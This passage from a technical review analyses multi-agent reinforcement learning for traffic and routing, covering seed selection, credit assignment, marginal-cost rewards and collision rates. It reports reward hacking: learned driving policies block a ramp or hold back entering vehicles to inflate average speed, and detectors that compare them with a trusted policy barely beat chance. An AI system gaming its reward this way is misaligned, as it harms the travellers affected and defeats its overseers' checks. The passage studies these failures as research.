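A direct test of the co-learning explanation would keep the share at 40% but freeze the policy of three quarters of the learning cars, so that only a tenth of all traffic continues to learn. The training settings and the number of episodes the buffer covers should stay the same. If the oscillation stops, co-learning is probably the cause. Otherwise, the algorithm or its settings are more likely causes. Saving the policy at successive peaks and troughs and testing each version on matched traffic would help show whether the driving really got worse in the troughs.

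Vinitsky and colleagues suggest trying a centralised critic. It might well help, but an improvement would be weaker evidence about the cause, because a centralised critic also makes it easier to work out which car's action produced a reward.

More recent work on bottlenecks has also avoided the problem by planning instead of learning. Liu, Xie and Xiong (2025), in *Optimizing Highway Traffic Flow in Mixed Autonomy*, count non-stationarity among the limitations of reinforcement learning for traffic. In their method, automated cars choose their speeds one after another, each accounting for the others' latest plans. In simulations of a bottleneck on a Shanghai expressway, this reduced average travel time compared with conventional predictive control. The method requires a traffic model and instantaneous communication between cars, neither of which the Bay Bridge controllers needed.

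### Keeping the best of 35 runs

The throughput figures come from selected runs. For each share and set of observations, Vinitsky and colleagues searched for good training settings, then trained 35 seeds with those settings and kept the best one. This is a reasonable way to find a controller, because a city that wants to relieve a bridge needs only one good policy.

But the best result is weak evidence of how reliable the training was. Even if only one run in ten ended with a good policy, the chance of finding at least one among 35 runs would be $1-0.9^{35}$, or about 97%. A method that usually fails could therefore have the same best throughput as one that nearly always works. Reliability matters to anyone who has to retrain the controller for another bridge, has computing time for only three seeds, or wants the cars to keep learning in real traffic.

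Selection also favours lucky scores. If 35 policies are equally good and their measured returns differ only by normally distributed noise, the highest return will be about 2.1 standard deviations above the true value on average. On an oscillating curve, the selected policy may simply come from a run that was at a peak when training stopped. The team tested the selected policies separately, and fresh test runs remove this bias from the throughput estimate. Those tests measure how much one controller's results vary with traffic, but not how much training results vary between seeds.

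Selection may not have fully made up for the instability. The team also trained "universal" controllers without a seed search, randomly setting the share of learning cars between 5% and 40% in each episode. At high shares, one of these controllers still let out 250 more vehicles an hour than the controllers trained specifically for those shares. Vinitsky and colleagues say it is unclear whether their high-share policies are close to optimal.

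### Why a car might refuse to leave

On an open road network, where vehicles enter and leave, a shared reward may not give every car the same interest as the group, because a car stops receiving rewards when it exits. Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two cars each decide once whether to go or wait. If both go, they cause congestion and each receives a reward of 1. If one goes and the other waits, traffic flows well, and every car still receiving rewards gets 2. If both wait, nothing gets through.

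| Choices | Returns if cars earn after exiting | Returns if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Both go | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Car 1 goes, car 2 waits | 2 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Car 1 waits, car 2 goes | 2 and 2 | 2 and 0 |
| Both wait | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

When cars keep receiving rewards after exiting, both do best if exactly one goes. This outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither car can gain by changing its choice alone. When rewards stop at the exit, a car whose partner goes gets 2 by waiting and only 1 by going. If its partner waits, the car gets nothing either way. Waiting is therefore never worse than going and sometimes better, and both waiting becomes a weak equilibrium, in which a car that switches alone loses nothing.

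The effect on learning becomes clearer if both cars share a policy, as they do on the simulated bridge, and each independently goes with probability $q$. Without earnings after the exit, going yields $q$ on average and waiting yields $2q$. Waiting pays better for any $q$ above zero, so learning pushes $q$ down. The average return per car is

$$2q-q^2$$

which falls from 0.75 at $q=0.5$ towards zero. Each car responds correctly to its own incentives, and the reward curve declines all the way. If cars do earn after exiting, going yields $2-q$ and waiting yields $2q$. These are equal at $q=2/3$, where the average return is $4/3$, the highest that two cars can reach by choosing independently with the same probability.

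One remedy is to keep rewarding cars after they leave, but this adds noise because a car that left early is rewarded for many events it had little to do with. Vinitsky and colleagues instead sent exiting cars back to the start during training, so leaving no longer ended a car's rewards. They switched this off for the final tests, in case the cars had learned to exploit the loop. The training curves and the throughput figures therefore come from slightly different road systems.

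The problem also occurs outside traffic. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng and colleagues, 2021) calls it "posthumous credit assignment": an agent that leaves early has to learn from group rewards that it never receives. The usual solution keeps such an agent in a dummy state until the episode ends, which wastes computation and makes the critic harder to train. Cohen and colleagues replaced the dummy states with a centralised critic that accepts a varying number of active agents, which performed significantly better than standard methods on tasks where agents appear or disappear.

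Agents that come and go still cause problems for standard algorithms. In *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025) trained simulated firefighters that sometimes had to stop to recharge or repair their equipment, while new fires broke out. Performance dropped and the training losses became unstable. They attribute this to misassigned credit, which is plausible, although the changing conditions also make the task harder.

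### How to raise average speed by keeping cars out

Average speed seems a natural measure of traffic flow, and earlier work with the same simulation software used it. Cui, Macke and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion*, showed that a learner can manipulate it on an open road network. The measure is

$$\bar v=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}v_{i,t}$$

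where $v_{i,t}$ is the speed of vehicle $i$ and $n_t$ here counts the vehicles on the simulated road at step $t$. A vehicle that is still waiting to enter does not count.

A learning car can exploit this by slowing down right after it enters. The simulator then has no room to add the next vehicles, and the cars ahead have more space and can speed up. Suppose 20 cars travel at 10 metres per second. If ten have to wait outside and the other ten reach 20 metres per second, the measured average doubles. Counting the ten stationary cars would bring the average back to 10 metres per second.

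Cui and colleagues tested this on a simulated motorway with a ramp, where 2,200 vehicles an hour tried to enter. A single policy controlled up to five automated cars at once, so this version did not involve independent learners. The researchers trained the policy with different rewards and compared its results with those of ordinary simulated drivers.

| Reward | Vehicles entering per hour | Vehicles leaving per hour | Average speed (m/s) |
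|---|---|---|---|
| None (human drivers only) | 1,725 | 1,558 | 7.3 |
| Average speed | 1,408 | 1,379 | 19.3 |
| Outflow | 1,865 | 1,804 | 16.2 |

Rewarding average speed made traffic more than twice as fast as with human drivers, but 11% fewer vehicles got through. Dividing flow by speed gives an estimated density of about 60 vehicles per kilometre with human drivers and 20 under the speed reward, so the policy sped up traffic largely by reducing the number of vehicles on the road.

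Cui and colleagues proposed outflow, the number of vehicles leaving per hour, as a better measure. Keeping vehicles out eventually lowers outflow, because a vehicle that never enters can't leave. Training on outflow produced a slightly lower average speed than training on speed, but 31% more vehicles got through.

Outflow is harder to use as a reward when each car learns from its own experience. A car's driving mostly affects the outflow after it has left, so the car misses the reward for driving well, as in the two-car game. Rewarding average speed instead gives cars no reason to hurry. If all cars drive 700 metres at speed $v$, doubling $v$ doubles each car's reward per step but halves the number of steps, so the total stays the same. A car can also collect more reward by staying while others drive past.

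When Cui and colleagues rewarded each car only with the average speed of all traffic, a learning car would eventually stop and let merging vehicles pass at full speed. Outflow fell to 271 vehicles an hour, and average speed to 1.5 metres per second. Adding a bonus of 20 for leaving the network raised outflow to 1,745 vehicles an hour. The best version combined the bonus with a penalty for every step a car spent on the road and a small weight on average speed, and its outflow was 1,797.

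These figures also come from selected runs. Cui and colleagues trained each version three times, kept the policy with the highest return and tested it on 100 fixed traffic seeds. They mention that performance varied a lot during training and that the policies did not always reach the reported results.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) later found another way to exploit average speed. They trained policies of different sizes to maximize it at a motorway ramp. Smaller neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the main road a little. Larger ones stopped the automated car on the ramp, so the many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake. Average speed rose, but the average journey became much longer because the people on the ramp were stuck. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect such policies automatically, using three detectors that compared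 their actions with those of a trusted policy. On this task, the detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one between 53% and 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The blocked ramp has since become a standard example of reward hacking, in which a learner scores well on the reward but does badly at what the reward was meant to encourage. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses it as a test environment.

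Outflow would not necessarily reveal a blocked ramp either. In the experiment by Cui and colleagues, the ramp supplied only 200 of the 2,200 vehicles an hour, so a policy that shut it completely could still increase total outflow if this raised the main road's outflow by more than 200 vehicles an hour. Zhang, Macke and colleagues, in *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction*, report average speed alongside outflow because the same outflow can occur in slow, congested traffic and in fast, free-flowing traffic. To detect a blocked ramp, an experimenter would also need the waiting times of individual vehicles, including those still waiting to enter.

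## Learning to choose routes: isolating the effect of other learners

Vinitsky and colleagues attributed the oscillating curves on the bridge to co-learning, but raising the share of learning cars also changed several other things. A much smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the cause. Tayeen, Biswal and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents*, trained one router in a computer network twice, first as the only learner and then alongside a second learning router. Routers can't collide, so the comparison concerns only delay.

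### The same router with and without a learning neighbour

The simulated network had 11 routers, and one consumer requested data from one producer at a constant rate. A router labelled N3 learned whether to forward requests through N6 or N9. Its reward for each short period was

$$-\left(\text{mean round-trip time in seconds}+4R\right)$$

where $R$ is the number of repeat transmissions over the chosen link. A round trip from N3 along the best path takes about 0.05 seconds in theory, so one lost packet can cost about 80 times as much as a normal round trip.

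In one run, N3 learned alone while every other router already used the best path. In the other, N9 also learned, choosing between two onward links, and N3's total reward per episode was lower and fluctuated more. Tayeen and colleagues published both reward curves but did not quantify the difference.

N3's delays depend on where N9 sends the packets. If N9 tries a slow link, N3 measures long delays and shifts its packets to N6. N9 then carries less traffic, its links clear, and its own estimates change. By the time N3 tries N9 again, N9 may be using a different link, and N3's delay estimate for N9 would then be out of date.

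N3's curve from the second run would not have been enough on its own to identify the cause, because poor training settings can also make rewards oscillate. Tayeen and colleagues, for example, got larger oscillations just by removing the buffer of stored experience. Comparing the two runs rules out such explanations because N3, the network and the request rate were the same in both.

The comparison does not separate two effects, because when N9 started learning it also stopped using the best path, so N3 had a worse neighbour as well as a changing one. A third run could separate them by freezing N9 halfway through its training. If N3's reward then settled at a low level, N9's poor choices would explain the low level and its continued learning would explain the fluctuation.

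The network delivered 10 to 36% more data per second with a fixed rule, which uses the shortest path until that path fails, than with four learning routers.

### How drivers chase each other between two roads

Route choice on roads has the same feedback, and a two-road game makes it easy to calculate. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, use two identical roads. If $n$ of $N$ commuters take a road, the trip lasts

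$$20+80\,\frac{n}{N}$$

minutes. An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip, and nobody can gain by switching alone.

Suppose 50 drivers start with 30 on road A and 20 on road B. Road A takes 68 minutes and road B takes 52. A driver who moves to B alone would need 53.6 minutes and save more than 14. If five drivers moved, the two roads would take equally long. But if all 30 decide to move, B carries 50 cars the next day and takes 100 minutes. The empty road A then looks better, so everyone moves there, and the trip takes 100 minutes again.

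Whether the imbalance shrinks depends on how many drivers switch at once. If a fraction $q$ of the drivers on A move, A's surplus of 10 cars becomes $10-60q$. The roads balance at $q=1/6$. Above $q=1/3$, the new imbalance is larger than the old one and reversed. Small or staggered policy updates can therefore settle where large simultaneous ones oscillate.

Average travel time doesn't show this oscillation. Once all 50 drivers switch roads together every day, the average stays at 100 minutes.

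Ezaki and colleagues observed nearly this with 50 language-model agents. The agents received their own recent travel times in each prompt but were not trained by reinforcement learning. In one run, the split went from 21:29 to 29:21 and then to 2:48. Across runs, about 99% of agents switched roads each day, and the average trip took 96 minutes. In another version, a daily message named the emptier road but warned that many drivers would probably switch to it. About 96% of agents then crowded onto one road and only 7% switched on a typical day, yet the average trip took 95 minutes, almost the same as when nearly all of them switched.

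Learning at the same time does not always cause oscillation. Ezaki and colleagues also simulated simple learners that usually chose the road with the lower estimated travel time. When they learned only from their own trips, a road's share of traffic typically differed from 50% by 6 percentage points. When they also saw the previous day's travel times for both roads, the difference rose to 44 points. The extra information was accurate, but it made them react in the same way at the same time.

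### Self-driving cars among human commuters

In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) simulated this problem with cars that do learn from rewards. In their toy network, drivers choose between a short route and a slightly longer one. The routes cross, and cars on the short route have to give way.

At first, all 22 drivers were simulated humans. Over 200 days, they settled on the short route, which was best both for each driver and for the group. Ten of them then switched to self-driving cars, which had to learn from scratch which route to take over about 300 days. The other 12 kept to the short route.

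The experimenters tried three learning algorithms. IDQN trains each car independently to estimate the reward from each route. UCB prefers routes with good past results but gives a bonus to routes the car has rarely tried. MAPPO uses a centralised critic. The table gives average travel times in seconds over the last 100 days, when the cars no longer explored. The right-hand columns show runs with the marginal-cost reward, explained below, which brought the cars close to the best arrangement.

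| Algorithm | Cars, selfish reward | Humans, selfish reward | Cars, marginal-cost reward | Humans, marginal-cost reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 65.7 | 65.1 | 57.9 | 51.2 |
| MAPPO | 62.0 | 64.4 | 57.7 | 51.1 |
| IDQN | 64.1 | 70.3 | 59.2 | 51.7 |

With IDQN, selfish learning lengthened trips by about 5 seconds for the self-driving cars and almost 19 for the humans, although the humans had not changed their behaviour. The average over all 22 drivers rose from 55.1 to 67.5 seconds, which shows that trips took longer but not that the humans bore most of the delay.

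The priority rule explains why the humans lose so much. Every self-driving car that takes the longer route makes drivers on the short route wait, and a selfish reward doesn't include their waiting time. The self-driving cars also delay each other. On one sample day, a self-driving car on the short route lost 21 seconds to one car on the longer route and 9.6 seconds to another. While other cars are exploring, the short route can look worse than it would if everyone used it.

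Psarou (2026) reports in *Optimizing Urban Route Choice for Autonomous Vehicles using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of this research, that some of seven standard algorithms never found the best arrangement in the toy network, while others needed the equivalent of several years of daily commuting to find it. When the team varied departure times at random and let the human drivers adapt, the cars failed to find the best arrangement even after long training.

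### Who pays while the cars learn

Testing the finished policies does not measure the harm to people during training. In the same overview, Psarou notes that cars learning at the same time can lengthen trips for human drivers as well as themselves. In a simulation of the German city of Ingolstadt, the cars still had not found the best arrangement after many training episodes, and travel times fluctuated.

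This would matter less if all the training could take place in simulation, but nobody has an accurate model of how people choose routes, as Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2026) point out in a position paper on cooperation between cities and machine-learning researchers. If companies train cars on real streets, some of the harm falls on other drivers, who may change their own routes in response. Psarou and colleagues argue that city authorities should monitor the algorithms.

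To track such losses over time, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos propose the "Price of Learning" in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026). It is the expected total travel cost at a given moment in training divided by the lowest possible total. In the two-road game, the even split is stable and has a ratio of 1. When all drivers take one road, the ratio is $100/60$, or 1.67. An analysis of the stable outcome alone would miss this inefficiency. In their own simulations, expanding a transport network could make travel more efficient overall but also more unequal, because fast learners took the new routes before others adapted.

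Some losses also remain after training. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt, each with four possible routes. After 300 days of human driving, 40% of the vehicles became self-driving and learned independently for 10,000 days, or about 27 years of daily trips. They then switched off learning and tested the policies for 100 days.

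Compared with the period before self-driving cars arrived, those cars made their trips 3.74% faster on average, while human drivers became 1.66% slower. The average over everyone was

$$0.6\times(-1.66)+0.4\times3.74=+0.50$$

so travel improved by half a percent overall although the larger group was worse off. More episodes would estimate the 0.50 more precisely without revealing the human loss. Reporting the two groups separately reveals it immediately.

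Humans sometimes do better than the agents. Ezaki and colleagues also ran the two-road game with groups of 15 language-model agents and 5 people, and the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. Their trips averaged 44 minutes, against 80 for the agents. The average for the whole group, 71 minutes, hides how much longer the agents' trips were.

### Charging each car for the delay it causes

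One remedy is to include other drivers' delays in each car's reward. In the Ingolstadt study, self-driving car $i$ received

$$r_i=-e_i-\beta m_i,\qquad m_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\left(e_j-e_j^{(-i)}\right)$$

where $e_i$ is the car's own travel time and $e_j^{(-i)}$ is the time driver $j$ would need if car $i$ were not on the road. The sum $m_i$ is the car's marginal cost. The weight $\beta$ sets how much it counts, and $\beta=0$ gives the selfish reward. To calculate $m_i$, the experimenters simulate a day with everyone present, remove car $i$, and simulate the day again with all other routes and departure times unchanged. Adding up how much time the others save gives the marginal cost.

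An invented example shows how this changes the choice of route. Ten drivers choose between a long road that always takes 31 minutes and a short road that takes $10+2n$ minutes when $n$ of them use it. Four of the drivers are humans who always take the short road, and the other six are self-driving cars that learn which road to take. If the cars are selfish, all ten drivers take the short road, because even then it takes 30 minutes, one less than the long road.

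Removing one of those cars would save each of the other nine drivers 2 minutes, so its marginal cost is 18 minutes. At $\beta=1$, the short road counts as $30+18=48$ minutes for that car, so the long road looks better. Cars keep leaving until five drivers remain on the short road. For the one self-driving car still among them, the short road counts as $20+8=28$ minutes, so it stays. For a sixth driver, the short road would count as $22+10=32$ minutes, and the long road would look better.

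| $\beta$ | Self-driving cars on the short road | Average for humans | Average for self-driving cars | Average for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 20.0 | 29.2 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 18.0 | 31.0 | 25.8 |

At $\beta=1$, both groups save time on average, but five of the six self-driving cars lose a minute while the sixth saves ten. At $\beta=2$, the sixth car leaves the short road too. This helps the humans a little more, but the self-driving cars are slower than when they were selfish, and the average for all ten drivers is slightly worse than at $\beta=1$.

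The Ingolstadt results follow a similar pattern. A weight of 0.1 reduced the human loss from 1.66% to 1.06% and raised the overall gain from 0.50% to 0.88%. Doubling the weight reduced the human loss by another 0.1 percentage points but also reduced the self-driving cars' gain by 1.3 points. Psarou and colleagues also conclude that the cars do better at 0.1 than with selfish rewards, but this is less certain because their gain rose only from 3.74% to 3.79%, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points across three repetitions.

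With about 414 self-driving cars and 10,000 training days, the method needs over four million extra simulations. The team therefore tried applying it to only the 10% of cars whose choices seemed to affect total travel time most. Those cars ended up 0.18% slower than the human drivers they had replaced, while the remaining self-driving cars became 4.21% faster. The average improvement across all self-driving cars barely changed, at 3.78%.

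### Does the new reward make the environment more stable?

The 2025 study and its short 2026 version, *Autonomous Vehicles need Social Awareness to Find Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, present marginal cost mainly as a way to make learning faster and more reliable. The 2025 study adds that marginal cost can reduce non-stationarity by aligning the agents' objectives.

The argument uses the toy network, where a selfish car judges the longer route only by its own travel time, which depends heavily on what the other learners are trying. The new reward also penalizes the car whenever it delays drivers on the short route. The short route then looks better earlier in training, so more cars settle on it and stop disturbing each other's estimates. The reward still depends on everyone's choices, so the environment is not stationary during training, but the cars may spend less time changing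 their policies.

Both versions apply the tanh function to each driver's delay before adding up the delays, which limits how much any one delay can count. If the function takes delays in seconds, 9.6 and 21 seconds both count as almost exactly 1, so the sum is close to the number of delayed drivers. The toy experiments multiplied this sum by 200, so a car was penalized about three times as much for delaying one driver by a few seconds as for its own one-minute trip.

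With this strong incentive, the cars came close to the best arrangement after about 100 days in several tests, which supports the claim of faster learning. The evidence on non-stationarity is less direct, because the experimenters measured how many cars chose the best route rather than how much each car's environment changed.

Psarou and colleagues also argue that the reward does not change the game's equilibria. For the toy network, they checked all 1,024 combinations of routes and found the same single equilibrium with and without marginal cost. Their general proof assumes that the better route for a car is also better for the other drivers. That is true in the toy network but false in the ten-driver example, where raising $\beta$ from 0 to 1 reduces the number of drivers on the short road at equilibrium from ten to five. In such networks, the reward changes which equilibrium the drivers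 reach as well as how fast they reach it.

The team's test on the real road network of Saint-Arnoult gives much weaker support. Of the 111 drivers, 10 switched to self-driving cars, which learned with UCB for 300 days. Total travel time was 27,493.9 seconds when the cars learned selfishly and 27,488.8 seconds when they counted delays to all drivers. The difference is less than 0.05 seconds per driver and could easily be chance, since the selfish result had a standard deviation of 15.6 seconds.

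The same caution applies to the split between groups. The self-driving cars saved 7.2 seconds in total, more than the whole system did, so the other drivers together lost about 2 seconds. Six of the ten self-driving cars became faster and four became slower. One car saved 7.1 seconds, almost as much as the entire group. When the cars counted only delays to other self-driving cars, their total time fell by 3.7 seconds, but the total for all drivers rose by 0.9 seconds.

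### Simulated people and lost minutes

In both the toy network and the larger Ingolstadt study, the simulated human drivers stopped learning when the self-driving cars arrived. This makes it easier to attribute later changes to the cars, but it also means the drivers could not learn to avoid roads that the cars had made slower. The real people in the two-road game did adapt, and they ended up with the shorter trips. In a city, people's adaptation could also make the environment less stable for the cars. The size of the human losses in these simulations is therefore a poor forecast for real traffic.

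The networks were also small and regular. The largest had 1,035 vehicles, and each vehicle repeated its trip at the same time every day. Because demand was fixed, the experimenters could rule out growing traffic as a cause of longer trips.

All these studies measure delay rather than crashes. Delays affect many trips, so a few hundred drivers over 100 days give a fairly precise average for each group. The human loss of 1.66% had a standard deviation of only 0.19 points across repetitions. Averaging each group separately reveals this loss, which the overall average hid by offsetting it against another group's gain. Separate averages would help much less with crashes as rare as those in the eight-car example.

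## Changing traffic demand: separating arrivals from driving

Unlike in the route-choice studies, traffic demand varies in many training runs, so the reward curve can rise or fall even when every car drives as before. *Robust Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Regional Traffic Signal Control Under Demand Fluctuations* (2025) notes that most studies of learned traffic signal control have overlooked how fluctuating demand affects the algorithms.

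### More reward and more crashes at a busier intersection

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Non-signalized Intersections*, trained automated cars to cross a simulated intersection without traffic lights. Cars approached on eight lanes. One learning algorithm controlled up to eight of them at a time, and simulated human drivers made up the rest. The team trained a policy with 150 vehicles an hour in each lane, then trained another with 300. An episode lasted 20 seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second, and all controlled cars shared one reward:

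$$r_t=\sum_{i}\Big(v_i-0.5\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{car } i \text{ is too slow}]-5\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{car } i \text{ collides}]\Big)$$

Here $v_i$ is the car's speed on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Guo and colleagues then limited each step's total to between −5 and 10.

Reward settled at a higher level in denser traffic because, Guo and colleagues explain, more fast-moving vehicles collect more reward in an episode. Crashes were also slightly higher by the end of training. For each density, the team then tested the saved policy with the highest reward and fewest crashes.

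| | 150 vehicles/hour/lane | 300 vehicles/hour/lane |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed (m/s) | 13.52 | 12.61 |
| Fuel use (ml/s) | 2.06 | 1.82 |
| Collisions | 0 | 4 |

Under this formula, the return depends strongly on the amount of traffic. A car covers $1.5\,v_i$ metres in one step, where $v_i$ is its speed divided by the maximum of 15 metres per second. The speed term therefore adds one point for every 1.5 metres that any controlled car drives. A car that crosses the whole 200 metres of road earns 133 points at any speed, provided it finishes before the episode ends. A car loses 5 points for a collision, the same number it earns by driving 7.5 metres, so one extra car can offset 26 of these penalties.

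Limiting the reward to a minimum of −5 per step weakens the penalty further. If two cars collide while nobody else is moving, the step's total is −10 or lower, which the limit raises to −5. A pile-up of all eight cars would also give −5 for that step.

A rough calculation shows how the result depends on the denominator. Suppose one car enters each lane at the start and others follow at regular intervals. At 150 cars an hour, the second car in each lane would arrive after 24 seconds, when the episode is already over. At 300 an hour, it would arrive after 12 seconds and have time to drive about 100 metres. The table combines these distances with the published collision counts, at 5 points per collision.

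| | 150 vehicles/hour/lane | 300 vehicles/hour/lane |
|---|---|---|
| Cars entering in 20 seconds | 8 | 16 |
| Total distance (m) | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Return | 1,067 | 1,580 |
| Return per car | 133 | 99 |
| Return per metre | 0.667 | 0.658 |
| Collisions per car | 0 | 0.25 |
| Collisions per kilometre | 0 | 1.7 |

The return rises by almost half. Return per car falls by a quarter, but mainly because the second group of cars runs out of time. Return per metre falls by just over 1%, entirely because of the collisions. Dividing by distance thus puts the two densities in the right order, but the penalty is so small that the collisions still barely show. (The calculation gives every car a reward, although the algorithm controlled at most eight at once, so the real gap in return was probably smaller.)

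Collision counts also need a denominator, such as the number of cars, because twice as many cars can have twice as many collisions without driving any worse. A rise from zero collisions to four is more than doubling would produce, but eight cars without a collision are weak evidence of safety. If each car had a 30% chance of crashing, independently of the others, all eight would still avoid a crash about 6% of the time. The four collisions may also not be four separate accidents. Guo and colleagues record a collision when the gap between two cars falls below 0.2 metres, so one contact that lasts several steps might be counted several times.

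They interpret the extra collisions as a sign that learned policies generalise poorly to busier traffic, but they trained a new policy for that traffic, so their comparison changes both the policy and the traffic density. Testing both saved policies at both densities would separate the two effects.

### Collision rates across 14 intersections

Fan (2025), in *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured collisions directly on a much larger network. It has 14 intersections, as does the model of Colorado Springs that Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Origin-Destination Pattern Effects on Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, had used before. Some intersections have traffic lights. At the others, robotic vehicles within 30 metres decide whether to stop or go, and all of them follow the same learned policy. Each vehicle's reward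 is

$$R=\alpha R_{\text{flow}}+\beta R_{\text{safety}}$$

$R_{\text{flow}}$ is $+d$ if the vehicle goes and $-d$ if it stops, where $d$ is the delay in its lane. $R_{\text{safety}}$ is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Fan specifies a negative $\beta$, which would turn the collision penalty into a bonus. This is presumably a sign error in the write-up.

This flow term would make a reward curve very hard to interpret, because the same decision earns more as congestion gets worse. Going earns $10\alpha$ points in a lane with a delay of 10 and $60\alpha$ points in a lane with a delay of 60. The collision penalty stays fixed, so it counts for relatively less in heavy traffic.

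Fan avoided this problem by judging the policies on their collision rate, the number of vehicles involved in at least one collision divided by the number that departed. The experiments varied the number of intersections without signals, the share of robotic vehicles (20, 40, 60 or 80%), the total number of vehicles, and whether vehicles could turn left. When left turns were not allowed, vehicles that would have turned left went straight. Each setting had 100 test runs of 1,000 seconds. The table averages the published rates over the four shares of robotic vehicles.

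| Intersections without signals | 7,897 vehicles | 5,911 vehicles | 7,897 vehicles, no left turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.93% | 0.54% | 0.47% |
| 10 | 1.02% | 0.85% | 1.68% |
| 8 | 1.24% | 1.13% | 1.03% |
| 6 | 1.83% | 1.31% | 1.78% |
| 4 | 2.52% | 1.84% | 1.28% |

Collision rates fell as robotic vehicles took over more intersections. With the higher number of vehicles, the average rate also fell from 2.18% when 20% of vehicles were robotic to 0.78% when 80% were. Removing left turns lowered the rate in 14 of 20 settings but raised it in all four settings with ten unsignalled intersections.

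Fan includes a baseline that had traffic lights at every intersection in the parent study, *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The baseline's collision rates ranged from 2.82 to 6.89%. At real intersections with traffic lights, far fewer vehicles crash within 17 minutes. Part of the robotic vehicles' advantage may therefore come from the simulated drivers or from how the simulator detects collisions.

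Cutting the number of vehicles by 25% lowered the average collision rate by 25%, from 1.51% to 1.13%. The number of vehicles in collisions fell by 44%, from about 119 to 67 per run. A drop of this size would be expected if collisions depend on encounters between pairs of vehicles, because the number of possible pairs falls with the square of the number of vehicles. An experimenter who saw only the count might easily credit the policy with most of the drop.

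The individual settings are less regular. With fewer vehicles, the collision rate fell in nine of the ten settings with 20 or 40% robotic vehicles, but in only four of the ten with 60 or 80%. In one setting, with eight unsignalled intersections and 60% robotic vehicles, it rose from 0.63 to 1.03%. Chance in the test runs is unlikely to explain this rise, because even 0.63% corresponds to about 5,000 vehicles in collisions over 100 runs. Fan suggests a non-linear interaction between traffic density and the policies. Another explanation is that the policies differed, because Fan trained for 1,000 episodes in every setting, and repeating the training might have produced a different pattern. As with the single intersection, running each saved policy at both levels of demand would help to distinguish these explanations.

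### How random arrivals obscure the effect of an action

Both studies changed the average demand on purpose, but random arrivals make it harder for an algorithm to learn which actions were good even if the average stays constant. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a program that assigns computing jobs to two equally fast servers. The best policy is to pick the shorter queue, but that choice may still produce a poor return if a burst of large jobs follows it, and a worse choice may produce a good return if few jobs arrive afterwards.

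They call such a problem an input-driven decision process. It adds a sequence of inputs $z_0,z_1,\dots$ to the usual states, actions and rewards:

$$s_{t+1}\sim P_s(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t,z_t),\qquad z_{t+1}\sim P_z(\cdot\mid z_0,\dots,z_t),\qquad r_t=r(s_t,a_t,z_t)$$

The inputs affect the next state and the reward, but neither the state nor the action appears in $P_z$. At an intersection, $z_t$ could be the list of cars that arrive at the edge of the network during step $t$. If $z$ is the whole sequence of arrivals and $G$ is the return, the variance of the return splits into two parts:

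$$\operatorname{Var}(G)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(G\mid z)\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid z]\big)$$

The first part is the variation that remains when the same traffic arrives every time, and the second is the variation caused by differences in traffic. For a single car in the eight-car example, differences in traffic account for 100 of the total variance of 106.5.

Policy-gradient algorithms suffer directly from this variance. They make an action more likely if the return after it was higher than a baseline, and less likely if it was lower. The update is an average of terms of the form

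$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid\omega_t)\,(G_t-b)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy, $\omega_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, $G_t$ is the return from that step onwards and $b$ is the baseline. The usual baseline is the average return from the current state over all the traffic that could follow. An action just before a rush of cars then looks bad, whatever its merits. Mao and colleagues instead use a baseline $b(\omega_t,z_{t:\infty})$ that depends on the arrivals that did follow, so the algorithm compares each return with what was achievable in that traffic.

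It may seem like cheating to use future arrivals. But the policy never receives them. The algorithm uses them only after the episode, when it knows which cars came, to judge the actions. The baseline also leaves the expected update unchanged, as a short derivation shows. Its expected contribution is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid\omega)\,b(\omega,z)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\omega,z}\Big[b(\omega,z)\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid\omega)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid\omega)\Big]$$

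This step uses the fact that, given the observation, the action is independent of future arrivals. The agent cannot foresee them and its action does not influence them. The baseline is therefore the same for every action and can move outside the sum. Since $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$, what remains inside is

$$\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid\omega)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid\omega)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

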